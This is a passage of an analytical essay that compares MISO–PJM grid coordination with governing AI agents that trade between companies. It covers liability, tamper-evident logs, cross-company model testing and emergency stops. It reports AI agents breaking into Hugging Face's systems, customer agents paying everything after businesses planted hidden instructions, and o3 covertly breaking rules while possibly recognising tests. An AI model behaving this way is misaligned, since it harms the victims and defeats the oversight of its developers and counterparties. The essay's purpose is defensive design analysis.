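A new transmission line can also relieve congestion, but it may stand in one region and mostly benefit the other. MISO and PJM's agreement separates joint projects that keep the grid reliable from those that make the markets cheaper to run. For years, a joint market project had to cost at least $20 million, which ruled out small repairs. RTO Insider's *PJM, MISO to Scrap $20M Threshold for Joint Tx Projects* (2015) reports that the operators decided to drop this minimum because it was blocking useful work. News summaries in RTO Insider's *Joint and Common Market* show that they later planned six projects under a new category for smaller upgrades, and planned their first major interregional project only after that.

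Under the agreement, when an upgrade adds capacity to a flowgate, the operators divide the new capacity in proportion to what each region pays. If one company from PJM's market pays for the whole upgrade, PJM gets the capacity even if the line is in MISO's region. Newcomers can therefore get capacity that the 2004 shares don't give them, but doing so is expensive.

### When an agent's limit is out of date

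Grid operators know each other's entitlements before power flows, but an AI agent's counterparty often cannot see the agent's limits. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the buyer lowered its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, and the agent never checked the limit again. If the agent agrees to pay $18,000, either the buyer pays $8,000 more than it meant to allow or the seller loses the sale.

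American law would probably hold the buyer to the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but that rule may not help when both sides use software.

Agency law, which governs what a representative can commit someone to, supports the same conclusion. If a company secretly reduces the authority of a person who buys on its behalf, a seller who reasonably relies on the old authority can usually still enforce the deal. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. That makes it even harder for a company to argue that its AI agent acted alone.

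The closest court decision involves software simpler than AI agents. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and the trading firm B2C2, which had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. The other traders had made a mistake, but the majority based its decision on what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not known such a mistake would occur. By this reasoning, the server seller could keep its sale unless the people who set up its agent knew about outdated limits or designed it to exploit them.

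Holding the buyer responsible is also sensible, because the buyer can prevent the error most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally place losses on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Reid and colleagues suggest that the buyer's agent ask for confirmation before closing the deal. But if the marketplace offered a live check of each buyer's limit and the seller ignored it, the seller would have a much weaker claim.

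The buyer might try to pass the loss on to its suppliers. Reid and colleagues trace the failure to how the buyer's own permission system was set up, so a claim against the model's developer looks weak. A claim against the company that built the system would depend on their contract, and software contracts often cap what the supplier owes.

The buyer and seller could instead set a price for such mistakes in advance, as grid operators do. For example, their contract could let either side cancel within 24 hours for a fee that covers the other's costs. If restocking the servers costs the seller $500, the buyer can pay that and avoid an $18,000 purchase. This works less well when the seller has already ordered special parts, so the fee should rise as the work proceeds.

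### When an outsider is hurt

A contract between the manufacturer and the distributor cannot settle what they owe a third person. Suppose the purchasing agent buys 2,000 litres of solvent in small parcels from five distributors. The manufacturer stores the solvent in an unsuitable building, and a fire injures a neighbour and causes $500,000 in losses. The neighbour has an obvious claim against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the neighbour would turn to the distributors and developers next, even though every order complied with their rules.

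Under negligence law, the neighbour would have to show that a defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure was a direct enough cause of the injury. Each defendant could reply that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the research institute LawAI, argues that this defence should not so easily protect developers in personal-injury cases. It attributes much of AI's unpredictability to developers' choices, such as preferring accuracy to interpretability. It concludes that courts should recognise a duty of care in broad categories of cases, but still decide carelessness and causation on the facts of each case.

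This would help the neighbour get past the first stage, but not necessarily win, because a distributor that sold 400 litres within an accepted exemption may have behaved reasonably. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability, under which developers of dangerous AI systems would pay even if they had not been careless. The neighbour would then not have to prove fault, but a developer could have to pay for a fire that the manufacturer was much better placed to prevent. Calabresi's rule would put most of the cost on the manufacturer, which alone knew the total and chose the building, but that would do little for the neighbour if the manufacturer has no money.

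Courts also need a rule for dividing the loss among several defendants, for example when they find the manufacturer 60% responsible, the distributors 30% and a developer 10%.

| Rule | What the neighbour recovers if the manufacturer cannot pay |
|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays only its own share | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each may have to pay the whole sum | Up to $500,000 |

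Joint and several liability protects the victim and gives each company a reason to care whether its counterparties are solvent and safe. It also makes the richest company the most likely to be sued, even if its part was small. American states differ on which rule applies and when.

New statutes rule out some defenses but don't specify how a court should divide the cost of the fire. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute cause and foreseeability, and blame each other. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which LawAI also discusses in a guide for lawmakers, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

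The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by making suppliers of defective products pay for injuries without proof of carelessness. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But the victim must still show a defect, which is difficult if each agent worked as designed. The directive protects individuals, so it would not compensate the server buyer for its $8,000. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so businesses often have to rely on their contracts.

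### Could early users gain lasting rights?

The grid's freeze date suggests that AI companies may find early divisions of shared resources hard to undo, though no AI company is known to have negotiated such shares. Suppose a busy website can handle 1,000 agent requests a minute. In the first year, developer A's agents send 700 and developer B's send 300, and the site fixes these as their shares. When the site later adds capacity for 200 more, it divides that in proportion to past use too, as the grid operators did with spare capacity, so A gets 140 and B gets 60. Developer C arrives in the third year with as many users as A, but gets nothing unless A or B lends it some capacity.

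Such a rule would make sense at first, because A's customers would have built their businesses around a certain speed, and fixed shares would prevent the site from promising the same capacity twice. However, A would have an incentive to send pointless requests before the cut-off date to increase its share. A would also be less willing to lend than PJM was, because C competes with A for customers. And once A had sold guaranteed speeds to its customers, it could cite their contracts against any proposed change.

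A website can usually add capacity more cheaply than a grid operator can build a line, so the shortage may not last. If it does last, the site could give every share an expiry date, reserve some capacity for newcomers and lend out unused shares. These terms would be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who the large users will be.

A distributor may also reasonably exempt a customer from some safety checks if it has bought solvent responsibly for ten years. But if that customer replaces its human buyers with an agent, the distributor should not assume that the agent deserves the same exemption. A trusted account would also be valuable to a dishonest buyer, who could take it over or buy the company that owns it.

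## Can one side check that the other is complying?

The payments between MISO and PJM depend on how much of the power on one operator's line comes from its neighbour's power stations. A meter on East's line can show a total of 100 MW, but not the neighbour's share. The neighbour calculates that share itself with a computer model, using each station's output and shift factor. PJM got this figure wrong from 2005 to 2009 before anyone noticed.

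### Thirty-four missing power stations

PJM's software left out 34 power stations in the Chicago area with a combined capacity of 6,100 MW, according to *Electricity Regulation Committee* (2011), a report in the *Energy Law Journal*. PJM therefore underestimated how much of its power was crossing MISO's lines.

Small errors of this kind can change the payment a lot, because the neighbour pays only for flow above its entitlement. In the triangle, the neighbour has a flow of 20 MW and an entitlement of 15 MW, so at a shadow price of $40 it owes East $200 an hour. If its software leaves out a station that contributes 4 MW, the calculated flow is 16 MW and the neighbour owes only $40 an hour. Understating the flow by a fifth therefore cuts the payment by four fifths. East's meter still shows 100 MW, and the missing 4 MW looks like loop flow from somewhere else.

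The bills gave little sign of a problem. Potomac Economics' *2009 State of the Market Report* shows that PJM was the net payer in every month of 2008 and 2009, so MISO was receiving money, but too little. MISO found the error in April 2009, and the error continued to affect bills until June. PJM had not kept the data needed to correct the whole period. From the remaining data, it estimated that it had underpaid by $65 million in the latest two years, including nearly $15 million in June 2008.

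The operators tried to settle the matter with their members and failed. In March and April 2010 they filed three complaints with FERC, claiming about $160 million in total.

| Complaint | Allegation | Sum claimed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO, on billing | PJM left the 34 stations out of its calculation | Up to $130 million | PJM admitted the error but denied that it owed anything |
| MISO, on relief | PJM changed the output of its own stations instead of using the joint procedure | More than $5 million | PJM denied liability |
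| PJM, on flowgates | MISO started the joint procedure for "substitute" flowgates | About $25 million | MISO denied it |

PJM argued that the contract allowed damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that time limits of two or three years applied to the claims. If PJM was right, an operator could underpay for years through an honest mistake and keep the money, so it would have little financial reason to check its own figures.

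FERC never had to decide the point. It combined the complaints in June 2010 and appointed a settlement judge. In January 2011 the operators agreed to drop all claims arising from the contract up to then, including any they did not yet know about, and FERC approved the settlement on 6 June.

Some of the trouble came from the contract. Potomac Economics listed five areas where it was unclear, such as when an operator had to test a new flowgate. If the two sides read a rule differently, nobody can check whether they are complying with it.

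### What the settlement created

The settlement gave each operator more access to the other's data so it could verify the bills. It also barred rebilling more than a year after the original bill. That limit gives both sides certainty, but under such a rule MISO could have recovered only about the last year of a four-year error.

The outside firm Utilicast completed a baseline review in January 2012. It found that both operators, MISO and PJM, were following the agreement, and made eighteen findings and recommendations, which the operators describe as opportunities for better communication and documentation. Since then the operators have reviewed themselves every two years, looking mainly at what has changed. They also keep a joint change log, which they discuss weekly and publish every quarter. A self-review is cheaper than an outside one, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both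 operators have overlooked.

With this data access, one operator can recompute the other's flow and compare the results, which the operators call shadow calculation. It works only while both have the same inputs. Operators set a flowgate's limit so that the line won't overload if some other piece of equipment fails. If that failure would also disconnect a power station, the station's output should not count towards the flow. MISO corrected its software to exclude this output in December 2022 but did not send its neighbours the list of disconnected stations until January 2024, so for 13 months PJM and SPP could not accurately recompute MISO's flow on the affected flowgates.

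#### Errors found since

Three later cases show how checking works in practice. In 2021 PJM introduced a faulty version of a file that lists the stations serving each area's customers and is used to calculate entitlements. *Summer 2021 Merit Order* (Scott, 2024) traces the discovery to an email in which MISO asked about some of the stations. PJM started investigating the next day and was using a corrected file three weeks later. Before the correction, MISO had been the net payer on the affected flowgates. Money then moved to MISO, two thirds of it for a single flowgate in Indiana.

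The two other cases, both from early 2025, come from PJM (2025). In one, PJM's control system sent MISO data wrongly showing that a piece of equipment was disconnected, so MISO's model showed congestion that did not exist. Staff noticed the high payments after six days but found nothing wrong on PJM's side in their first checks. The control rooms found the cause a week later. The operators then let MISO keep enough of the payments to cover what the error had cost its market and returned the rest. In the other, PJM paid for congestion on a flowgate that had qualified only because of stations that were usually switched off due to environmental limits.

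| Error | Time until discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 34 stations missing, from 2005 | About 4 years | Claims dropped in the settlement |
| Faulty entitlement file, 2021 | About 2 months | About $10 million moved from PJM to MISO |
| False equipment signal, 2025 | 2 weeks | MISO kept $3.2 million and returned $2.0 million |
| Flowgate that should not have qualified, 2025 | Found in a later review | MISO refunded $1.14 million |

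The operators may now find errors faster, but the table cannot prove it, because an error from 2025 that takes four years to find would not be in it yet.

Corrections can also hurt people who had no part in the mistake. In July 2013, a group of companies that supply electricity in MISO's region complained that they were bearing the cost of a later correction, according to FERC's *Indicated Load-Serving Entities v. Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc. and PJM Interconnection* (2013). Potomac Economics told FERC that the dispute involved roughly $7 million that PJM had paid MISO over two flowgates. Although the operators could agree on the right figure, the suppliers had already done business based on the wrong one.

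#### What routine reviews leave undone

The February 2026 review lists ten changes to software or procedures, three of which only moved MISO's programs to newer platforms. It also carries forward five unfinished topics, one of which dates from 2016. They include the better flowgate test, which is still on hold for lack of staff. The guide to recalculating past bills was still unfinished fifteen years after the settlement. The review gives its expected completion date as "by the end of 2025", although the review itself came out seven weeks after that date.

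Even under a regulator's order, neighbouring grid operators may change their methods at different times. FERC's Order No. 881 requires more accurate limits for power lines, including limits that change with the air temperature. PJM's deadline for full compliance was April 2026, and MISO's is December 2028. For up to 32 months, both could comply with the order while calculating their limits differently, and each would need to know which method the other was using before it could check the other's figures.

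The reviews keep old problems in public view, so the operators cannot quietly forget them. But the reviews have not brought in the staff needed to fix those problems.

### Why an agent's records stop at the boundary

Suppose an inspector asks why 2,000 litres of solvent left the distributor's warehouse without an end-use check. The inspector can discover that the two companies read the "authorised" field differently only by combining their records.

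Checking compliance may be difficult. The companies use different order numbers, and their clocks disagree by several minutes. The distributor deletes its agent's messages after 90 days. The manufacturer has since changed models and did not record which version placed the order. If one company ran both agents, it could at least order its staff to keep all records in one format. The controls that Reid and colleagues propose depend on standards for agents' identity, which they list as a gap. Their analysis also excludes cases where a person breaks the agreed rules, which is when the other side most needs reliable records.

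Known techniques could join the two sets of records:

1. Both agents attach the same transaction number to every message and record. Web services already pass such numbers to each other through a W3C standard called Trace Context. The haulier's agent could use the same number when it collects the goods.
2. Each company publishes a key for its agent and states who is responsible for it. Its own records show which model version and instructions the agent was using at the time.
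3. Each agent signs what it sends, and the other signs a receipt. The manufacturer cannot then deny the "yes", and the distributor cannot deny receiving it.
4. Each record includes a hash of the one before. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing a single letter of the data changes the code. If someone alters record 40 out of 100, the codes from there on no longer match.
5. Every hour, each company signs the latest segment of its log and sends the final hash to an outside log. Without this step, a company could alter a record and recalculate all the later codes. With it, the company can secretly rewrite only the last hour.

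The web already has a large system of this kind. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and in 2011 an intruder obtained false ones from the Dutch firm DigiNotar. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates issued without a site owner's permission. Each log arranges hashes of the certificates in a tree, so proving that one certificate is among a million takes about 20 hashes. A distributor could use the same method to show an inspector one order without revealing other customers' orders.

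### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true. If PJM had signed its flow figures from 2005 to 2009, every signature would have been valid even though the figures left out 34 power stations. Likewise, the purchasing agent's signed "yes" proves that the agent sent that answer, even if nobody checked the end use.

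A signature on a company's log cannot show that the log is complete. Comparing both companies' logs helps, because a signed receipt in one reveals that a message is missing from the other. But if the agents finish the deal by email, or both companies want to hide it, neither log will contain anything to compare.

A hash can prove that a surviving record is the original, but it cannot recover deleted data, so it would not have helped with the data PJM had not kept. The companies therefore need to agree on how long to keep their records, which should be at least as long as either side can bring a claim.

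Even with perfect records, one company can recheck only some of the other's conduct. MISO can recompute PJM's flow because the calculation is arithmetic on data they share. The distributor cannot rerun the purchasing agent's decision that way. It would need the model, the instructions and the manufacturer's private data, and even then the model might give a different answer. It can recheck a count, however. An auditor with access to the manufacturer's purchase records could verify a promise to buy no more than 20 litres a month from all sellers combined without a certificate, but a promise to "buy responsibly" is almost impossible to verify.

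### Testing another company's model

A company that cannot recheck decisions can test how the other company's model behaves. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so that the tests would measure the model and not the filters around it.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting higher-ranked instructions first, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini against some attempts to make them break their rules. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude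 models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were less useful. Whether that is a fault depends on the tester's standards, so these checks are subject to the same disagreement that separate rulebooks cause.

The exercise shows that competitors can examine each other's models without handing them over. But it was voluntary, and it tested one model at a time, so it could not show how two agents with conflicting rules behave when they trade with each other.

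Outside evaluators can learn more if the developer gives them access. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR had examined. In return for the access, METR needed approval from OpenAI's staff before publishing its report. METR also investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

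Tests of agents dealing with one another are rarer. In November 2025 Microsoft Research released Magentic Marketplace, a free simulated market in which customers' agents order from businesses' agents. Researchers can give each side a different developer's model. When businesses planted hidden instructions in their messages, customers' agents that used GPT-4o sent them all their payments, while customers' agents that used Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a business far more than having a good product.

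However, one research team set up all of those agents. The manufacturer and the distributor would learn more by connecting the agents they use to a copy of the ordering system that ships no real goods. They could then try an order with an ambiguous "authorised" field, or 100 orders of 20 litres, and see whether either agent stopped.

### Secrets, privacy and new versions

A developer may refuse such checks for fear that a competitor will use test access to copy its model or find weaknesses to exploit. MISO and PJM took less risk in opening their data because they are not competitors. An independent evaluator can reduce the risk by keeping the details confidential and publishing only the results. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, and they will trust it less if the developer can veto what it publishes. A better contract would let the developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions.

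Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing logs, since developer A's rules forbid the purchasing agent to reveal who its customer is. Sharing hashes instead of records helps, but a plain hash of a customer's name is weak protection because the distributor could hash the name of every coatings customer it knows of and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each name before hashing prevents this.

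An auditor can also detect common failures by checking a small random sample of records. Suppose 5% of the manufacturer's 1,000 orders lack a proper check. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are in order is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad order without seeing the other 940. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare failures. If only one of the 1,000 orders is bad, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it.

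The hardest problem is that models keep changing. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their results on 27 August 2025, Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-5. Further training can also change a model's conduct sharply. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, reported that extra training had cut the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests, because after the training its reasoning more often mentioned being tested.

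A joint change log would help. Each company would tell the other when it changed its agent's model, instructions or tools, and the two would rerun a short set of agreed tests before trading resumed. This is practical for a supply contract between two firms, but a marketplace with thousands of agents would have to automate it. A deployer can also report a new model version only if the model's developer announces it.

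A dishonest company could still pass the tests with one model and trade with another. The distributor's agent could make this riskier by occasionally offering to skip the end-use check during ordinary trading and seeing whether the purchasing agent accepts. The contract would have to permit such tests, and the distributor would have to cancel the order before it shipped.

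## Who can order a stop in an emergency?

Checking another company's conduct takes hours or days. If the distributor discovers at noon that 100 small orders are adding up to 2,000 litres of solvent, someone has to hold the remaining parcels before anyone settles whose rules apply. Neighbouring grid operators have faced similar decisions with even less time. In August 2003 nobody gave the necessary order and much of the north-east lost power, while in January 2018 the neighbours narrowly kept the system stable.

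### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The failure began in northern Ohio on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator. PJM was the coordinator for American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, so a problem on a line between the two utilities also crossed the boundary between the two coordinators' areas.

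Neither coordinator could see the whole problem. MISO's software for estimating the state of the network produced a bad result at 12:15 p.m. An analyst corrected the cause, forgot to turn the automatic updates back on, and went to lunch. The software then failed again because it did not account for a line in PJM's area that had gone out of service. MISO confirmed the outage with PJM by phone at about 3:30, and the software was fully working again at 4:04, two minutes before the collapse. PJM and AEP had not studied enough of FirstEnergy's lines to predict what would happen if two of them failed.

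FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 2:14. The company's operators did not know this, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | FirstEnergy's first major line touches a tree and shuts off | MISO found out after the blackout, and investigators found no sign that FirstEnergy knew sooner |
| 3:32 | A second line touches a tree and shuts off | MISO saw an overload and phoned FirstEnergy at 3:36, but thought the line was still working |
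| 3:35 | AEP asks PJM to arrange cuts to relieve a third line | AEP and PJM saw the overload but did not know that the second line had failed |
| 3:41 | The third line shuts off | AEP told FirstEnergy at 3:45 |
| 3:56 | PJM warns FirstEnergy that a fourth line is overloaded | FirstEnergy could not confirm it |
| 4:06 | The fourth line shuts off and the failure spreads | |

The neighbours tried to warn FirstEnergy. AEP phoned at 2:32 and again at 3:19 to report that the third line had briefly shut off, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and saw no problem. Later, as the warnings accumulated, a FirstEnergy operator still thought the trouble was elsewhere and said "AEP must have lost some major stuff". For the fourth line, FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to megawatts), while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076, so a flow of 1,200 would have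 been an emergency under their limit but not under FirstEnergy's.

Transmission loading relief, the remedy AEP and PJM chose, could not have worked. It usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the line failed six minutes after they began arranging it. Even an immediate cut of the 350 MW that AEP requested would have done little, because the procedure cuts long-distance trades and most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

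Investigators calculated that disconnecting customers who were using 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 MW. FirstEnergy had the authority to do this but did not understand its own situation. MISO had weaker authority because FirstEnergy had not signed its agreement with transmission owners, but the Task Force concluded that MISO should have given FirstEnergy orders anyway. PJM and MISO had no agreed procedure for acting when one of them noticed a dangerous overload in the other's area.

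#### What the investigators wanted changed

NERC, which still had to rely on voluntary compliance, told FirstEnergy to make sure it could cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an order from either MISO or its own operators. It also told MISO to check that its contracts let it give such orders, and PJM to improve its communication with neighbours. NERC set a deadline of 30 June 2004, less than a year after the blackout. The Task Force said the operators should also standardise their key terms and hold joint drills.

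The ten-minute rule lets either of two organisations start the same cut, so one can act if the other has lost its alarms. The distributor and the manufacturer could copy this by letting either company's duty manager pause the solvent orders. A promise to warn each other would be weaker. The industry's rules in 2003 already required a utility to tell its neighbours if it was in an emergency, but FirstEnergy could not do so because it had not recognised that it was in one.

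### A cold morning in January 2018

Only one transmission line directly joins the northern and southern parts of MISO's territory, so much of the power moving between them crosses the networks of SPP and other neighbours. The 2015 settlement limits the flow south to 3,000 MW. Because this limit comes from a contract, a flow can exceed it without overloading any line, or be unsafe while still below it.

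On 17 January 2018, severe cold increased demand and disabled power stations across the south central United States. By the morning peak, more than 30,000 MW of generation was unavailable in the affected parts of four grid coordinators' areas, according to FERC and NERC's *The South Central United States Cold Weather Bulk Electric System Event* (2019). One of the coordinators, MISO, had spare power in the north of its area but was running out in the south.

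At 5:04 a.m. MISO emailed SPP, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and Southern Company, a utility group to the south-east, asking them to raise the limit. At 5:39 MISO told SPP by phone that it had reached the limit, and offered to reduce the flow if SPP had an emergency. SPP replied that several of its lines were under strain but it was not yet in an emergency. The flow peaked at 4,331 MW at about 6:30. SPP refused the request to raise the limit shortly before 7:00, nearly two hours after the email.

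SPP neither approved the extra flow nor made MISO stop it. Declaring an emergency would have obliged MISO to act, but MISO had no reserves left in the south, and cutting the flow quickly would probably have meant disconnecting customers there. MISO's neighbours sold it emergency power instead, 700 MW from Southern Company and 300 MW from TVA, and the flow from the north began to fall soon after the deliveries started. SPP also had emergency power available but could not deliver it where it was needed.

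By 6:00, the operators had also planned which customers to disconnect if another line or power station failed. SPP had plans for five overloaded pieces of equipment and MISO had plans for 18. Before relying on such a plan, MISO checked whether the failure could spread across the wider grid. If it could, MISO might have had to disconnect customers in advance. The loss of one 1,163 MW power station would have forced MISO to cut off customers, but the station kept running and the system remained stable.

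AI companies could use the same distinction. They could prepare a stop for problems they can contain afterwards, such as a wrong order that is still in the warehouse. But the agent has to stop before taking a step that cannot be undone, such as releasing a customer's name.

### What emergency clauses promise

An emergency clause in the settlement that governed MISO's flow lets the parties temporarily raise or lower the limit to avoid or handle an emergency, as long as a higher flow does not cause an emergency for another party. Whoever wants the change must contact the affected coordinators and notify the rest. Each affected coordinator must then study the effect and reply.

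The clause was detailed, but the operating procedure behind it did not clearly set out what to do when MISO's flow affected a neighbour. The procedure also instructed MISO's operators to follow a forecast of the flow, which MISO's software updated every five minutes, although the metered flow could differ greatly from it. At 2:00 on the morning the clause was needed, the forecast was 2,183 MW and the measured flow was about 2,700 MW.

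The neighbours revised the procedure in December 2018. MISO now has to keep both figures within the limit and share five-day forecasts of the flow. The new version also lists the steps for relieving overloads in order and covers the possibility of disconnecting customers. FERC and NERC's staff wanted it to also clarify each operator's role and the timing. They recommended that a neighbour should have to declare an emergency, and so commit itself to the view that disconnection is necessary, before MISO takes the most drastic step of disconnecting customers to reduce the flow.

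A supply contract for the solvent could set stricter time limits. For example, it could let either company pause deliveries for four hours by calling a named person, and the pause would stand if nobody answered within 15 minutes. The contract would also need to define an emergency. Otherwise the distributor might pause orders whenever it was short of stock.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Companies rarely write a joint emergency procedure for contact they expect never to happen, so an accident like this is likely to begin without one.

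The power to stop such an intrusion is split between the two companies. The victim can close accounts, revoke keys and disconnect its own machines without asking anyone. But this only protects its own systems, and agents that are still running can look for another way in or another target. The developer can shut down all of the agents, whichever systems they have reached. A victim that detects the intrusion first therefore has to find out who the developer is and persuade it to shut them down.

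Both steps can be slow. Intruding agents might not identify their developer, so the victim may at first see only unusual requests from unfamiliar addresses. A developer that believes its test is isolated has the same reason to dismiss an outside warning as FirstEnergy had when its screens showed no alarms. OpenAI had full authority over the agents, but that would not have helped while its staff did not know they needed to use it.

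Developers could publish an emergency contact, staff it day and night, and let whoever answers halt a test at once. That person should not need proof that the complaint is right. Pausing a test for an hour does the developer little harm, whereas an intrusion can do a lot of damage in that time. The decision is harder when the agents are working for paying customers, because a pause would interrupt those customers' business.

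### Stopping the solvent order

Suppose the distributor's staff notice the pattern at noon. By then, 40 of the 100 parcels have left. The manufacturer has paid for another 30, which are waiting in the warehouse, and its purchasing agent has not yet ordered the last 30. The table shows five ways to intervene.

| Stop | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it leaves unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
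| Revoke the purchasing agent's credentials | Distributor | Seconds, or longer if an access token works until it expires | The 30 paid parcels still ship unless staff hold them |
| Block the buyer on the marketplace | Marketplace | Seconds | The paid parcels may still ship, and the agents may continue by email |
| Suspend payments | Card network or bank | At the next payment | The paid parcels still ship, and so do orders on invoice |
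| Shut off the agent's model | Developer A | Seconds to minutes | The agent cannot cancel the paid parcels, and its other jobs stop midway |
| Pause all trade automatically | Operator of the shared environment | Seconds after a trigger | Honest customers' orders wait too |

Each of these can prevent at least some of the last 30 orders, but someone has to call the haulier to bring back the 800 litres that have already left. Whether the 30 parcels in the warehouse ship depends on whether the stop reaches the distributor's shipping software. Revoking a login usually doesn't stop them, because that software already has the orders and needs nothing more from the purchasing agent.

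The manufacturer can stop the problem most precisely, because it can halt its own agent, cancel the paid parcels and leave everything else running. The software that carries out the agent's steps can halt it by not starting the next step. But the manufacturer's staff have to know about the problem first. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent goes wrong. An agent that places an order every ten seconds would place the last 30 orders in five minutes, probably before the distributor could reach the right person.

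That is a good reason to let the distributor or the marketplace act first, even under the view that each developer's rules apply only to its own agent. Either can refuse the purchasing agent's orders without controlling the agent. A contract can also give them a way to stop another company's agent, for example by requiring the manufacturer to halt its agent within ten minutes of a call. If the agent has spread its orders over five distributors, a coordinator could alert all five at once. But MISO's experience in 2003 suggests that a coordinator needs up-to-date information and clear authority before the emergency starts.

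Whoever can order a stop should practise doing it. The two companies could run a drill on a copy of the ordering system, with one pretending that its alarms have failed. They would find out whether the emergency number works at night and whether the warehouse holds back the parcels.

### False alarms and forged orders

A stop can itself cause harm. Suppose holding the remaining parcels for a day would cost the manufacturer $2,000, and a fire like the one described earlier would cost $500,000. If holding the parcels would certainly prevent the fire, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fire is above 0.4%, because 0.4% of $500,000 is $2,000. Pausing the whole marketplace might cost its customers $600,000 in total, which would not be worthwhile even if the fire were certain. The distributor can therefore order a narrow stop on weak evidence, but a marketplace needs much better evidence, or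 a much greater danger, to halt everyone.

Automatic stops can also make an emergency worse. Power lines have protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. In 2003 the relay on FirstEnergy's fourth line reacted to a heavy overload as if it were a short circuit. Relays on many other lines did the same, and each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force names this as one of three main reasons the blackout spread so far. Marketplaces that pause automatically when orders surge could have a similar problem. When one pauses, the buyers' agents would move to the next, and the surge there could trigger another pause.

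People who can order a stop may hesitate if they expect punishment for a mistake. In 2012 FERC approved a penalty against California's grid operator for disconnecting customers when no reliability standard required it, as FERC and NERC staff mention in a footnote. Some penalty for careless stops is reasonable, because they harm the people who lose power. But the rule has to protect operators who made a sensible decision with the information they had, so that others don't wait too long to order a stop.

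Forged orders are a greater danger for AI agents than for grid operators, who know each other's control rooms. A competitor could send the purchasing agent a false stop order just before the manufacturer's deadline, or a thief could use a stolen key to halt every sale on a marketplace. An agent that treats a stranger's message only as information to weigh is partly protected from forged orders, but it may also fail to stop when a stranger's warning is genuine.

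Companies can reduce the damage by limiting what an emergency order can do. It could hold parcels but not cancel them, so an attacker could only delay deliveries. It could also lapse after four hours unless a person confirms it by calling a number that both companies already have. A dishonest buyer's agent could then wait for the hold to end, so the distributor needs staff who can investigate within those four hours.

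The companies also have to agree on who can restart trade. NERC required FirstEnergy's emergency plan to cover reconnecting customers after the emergency. In the solvent sale, the manufacturer should not be able to lift a pause that the distributor imposed, but the distributor should have to release the parcels as soon as someone completes the end-use check.
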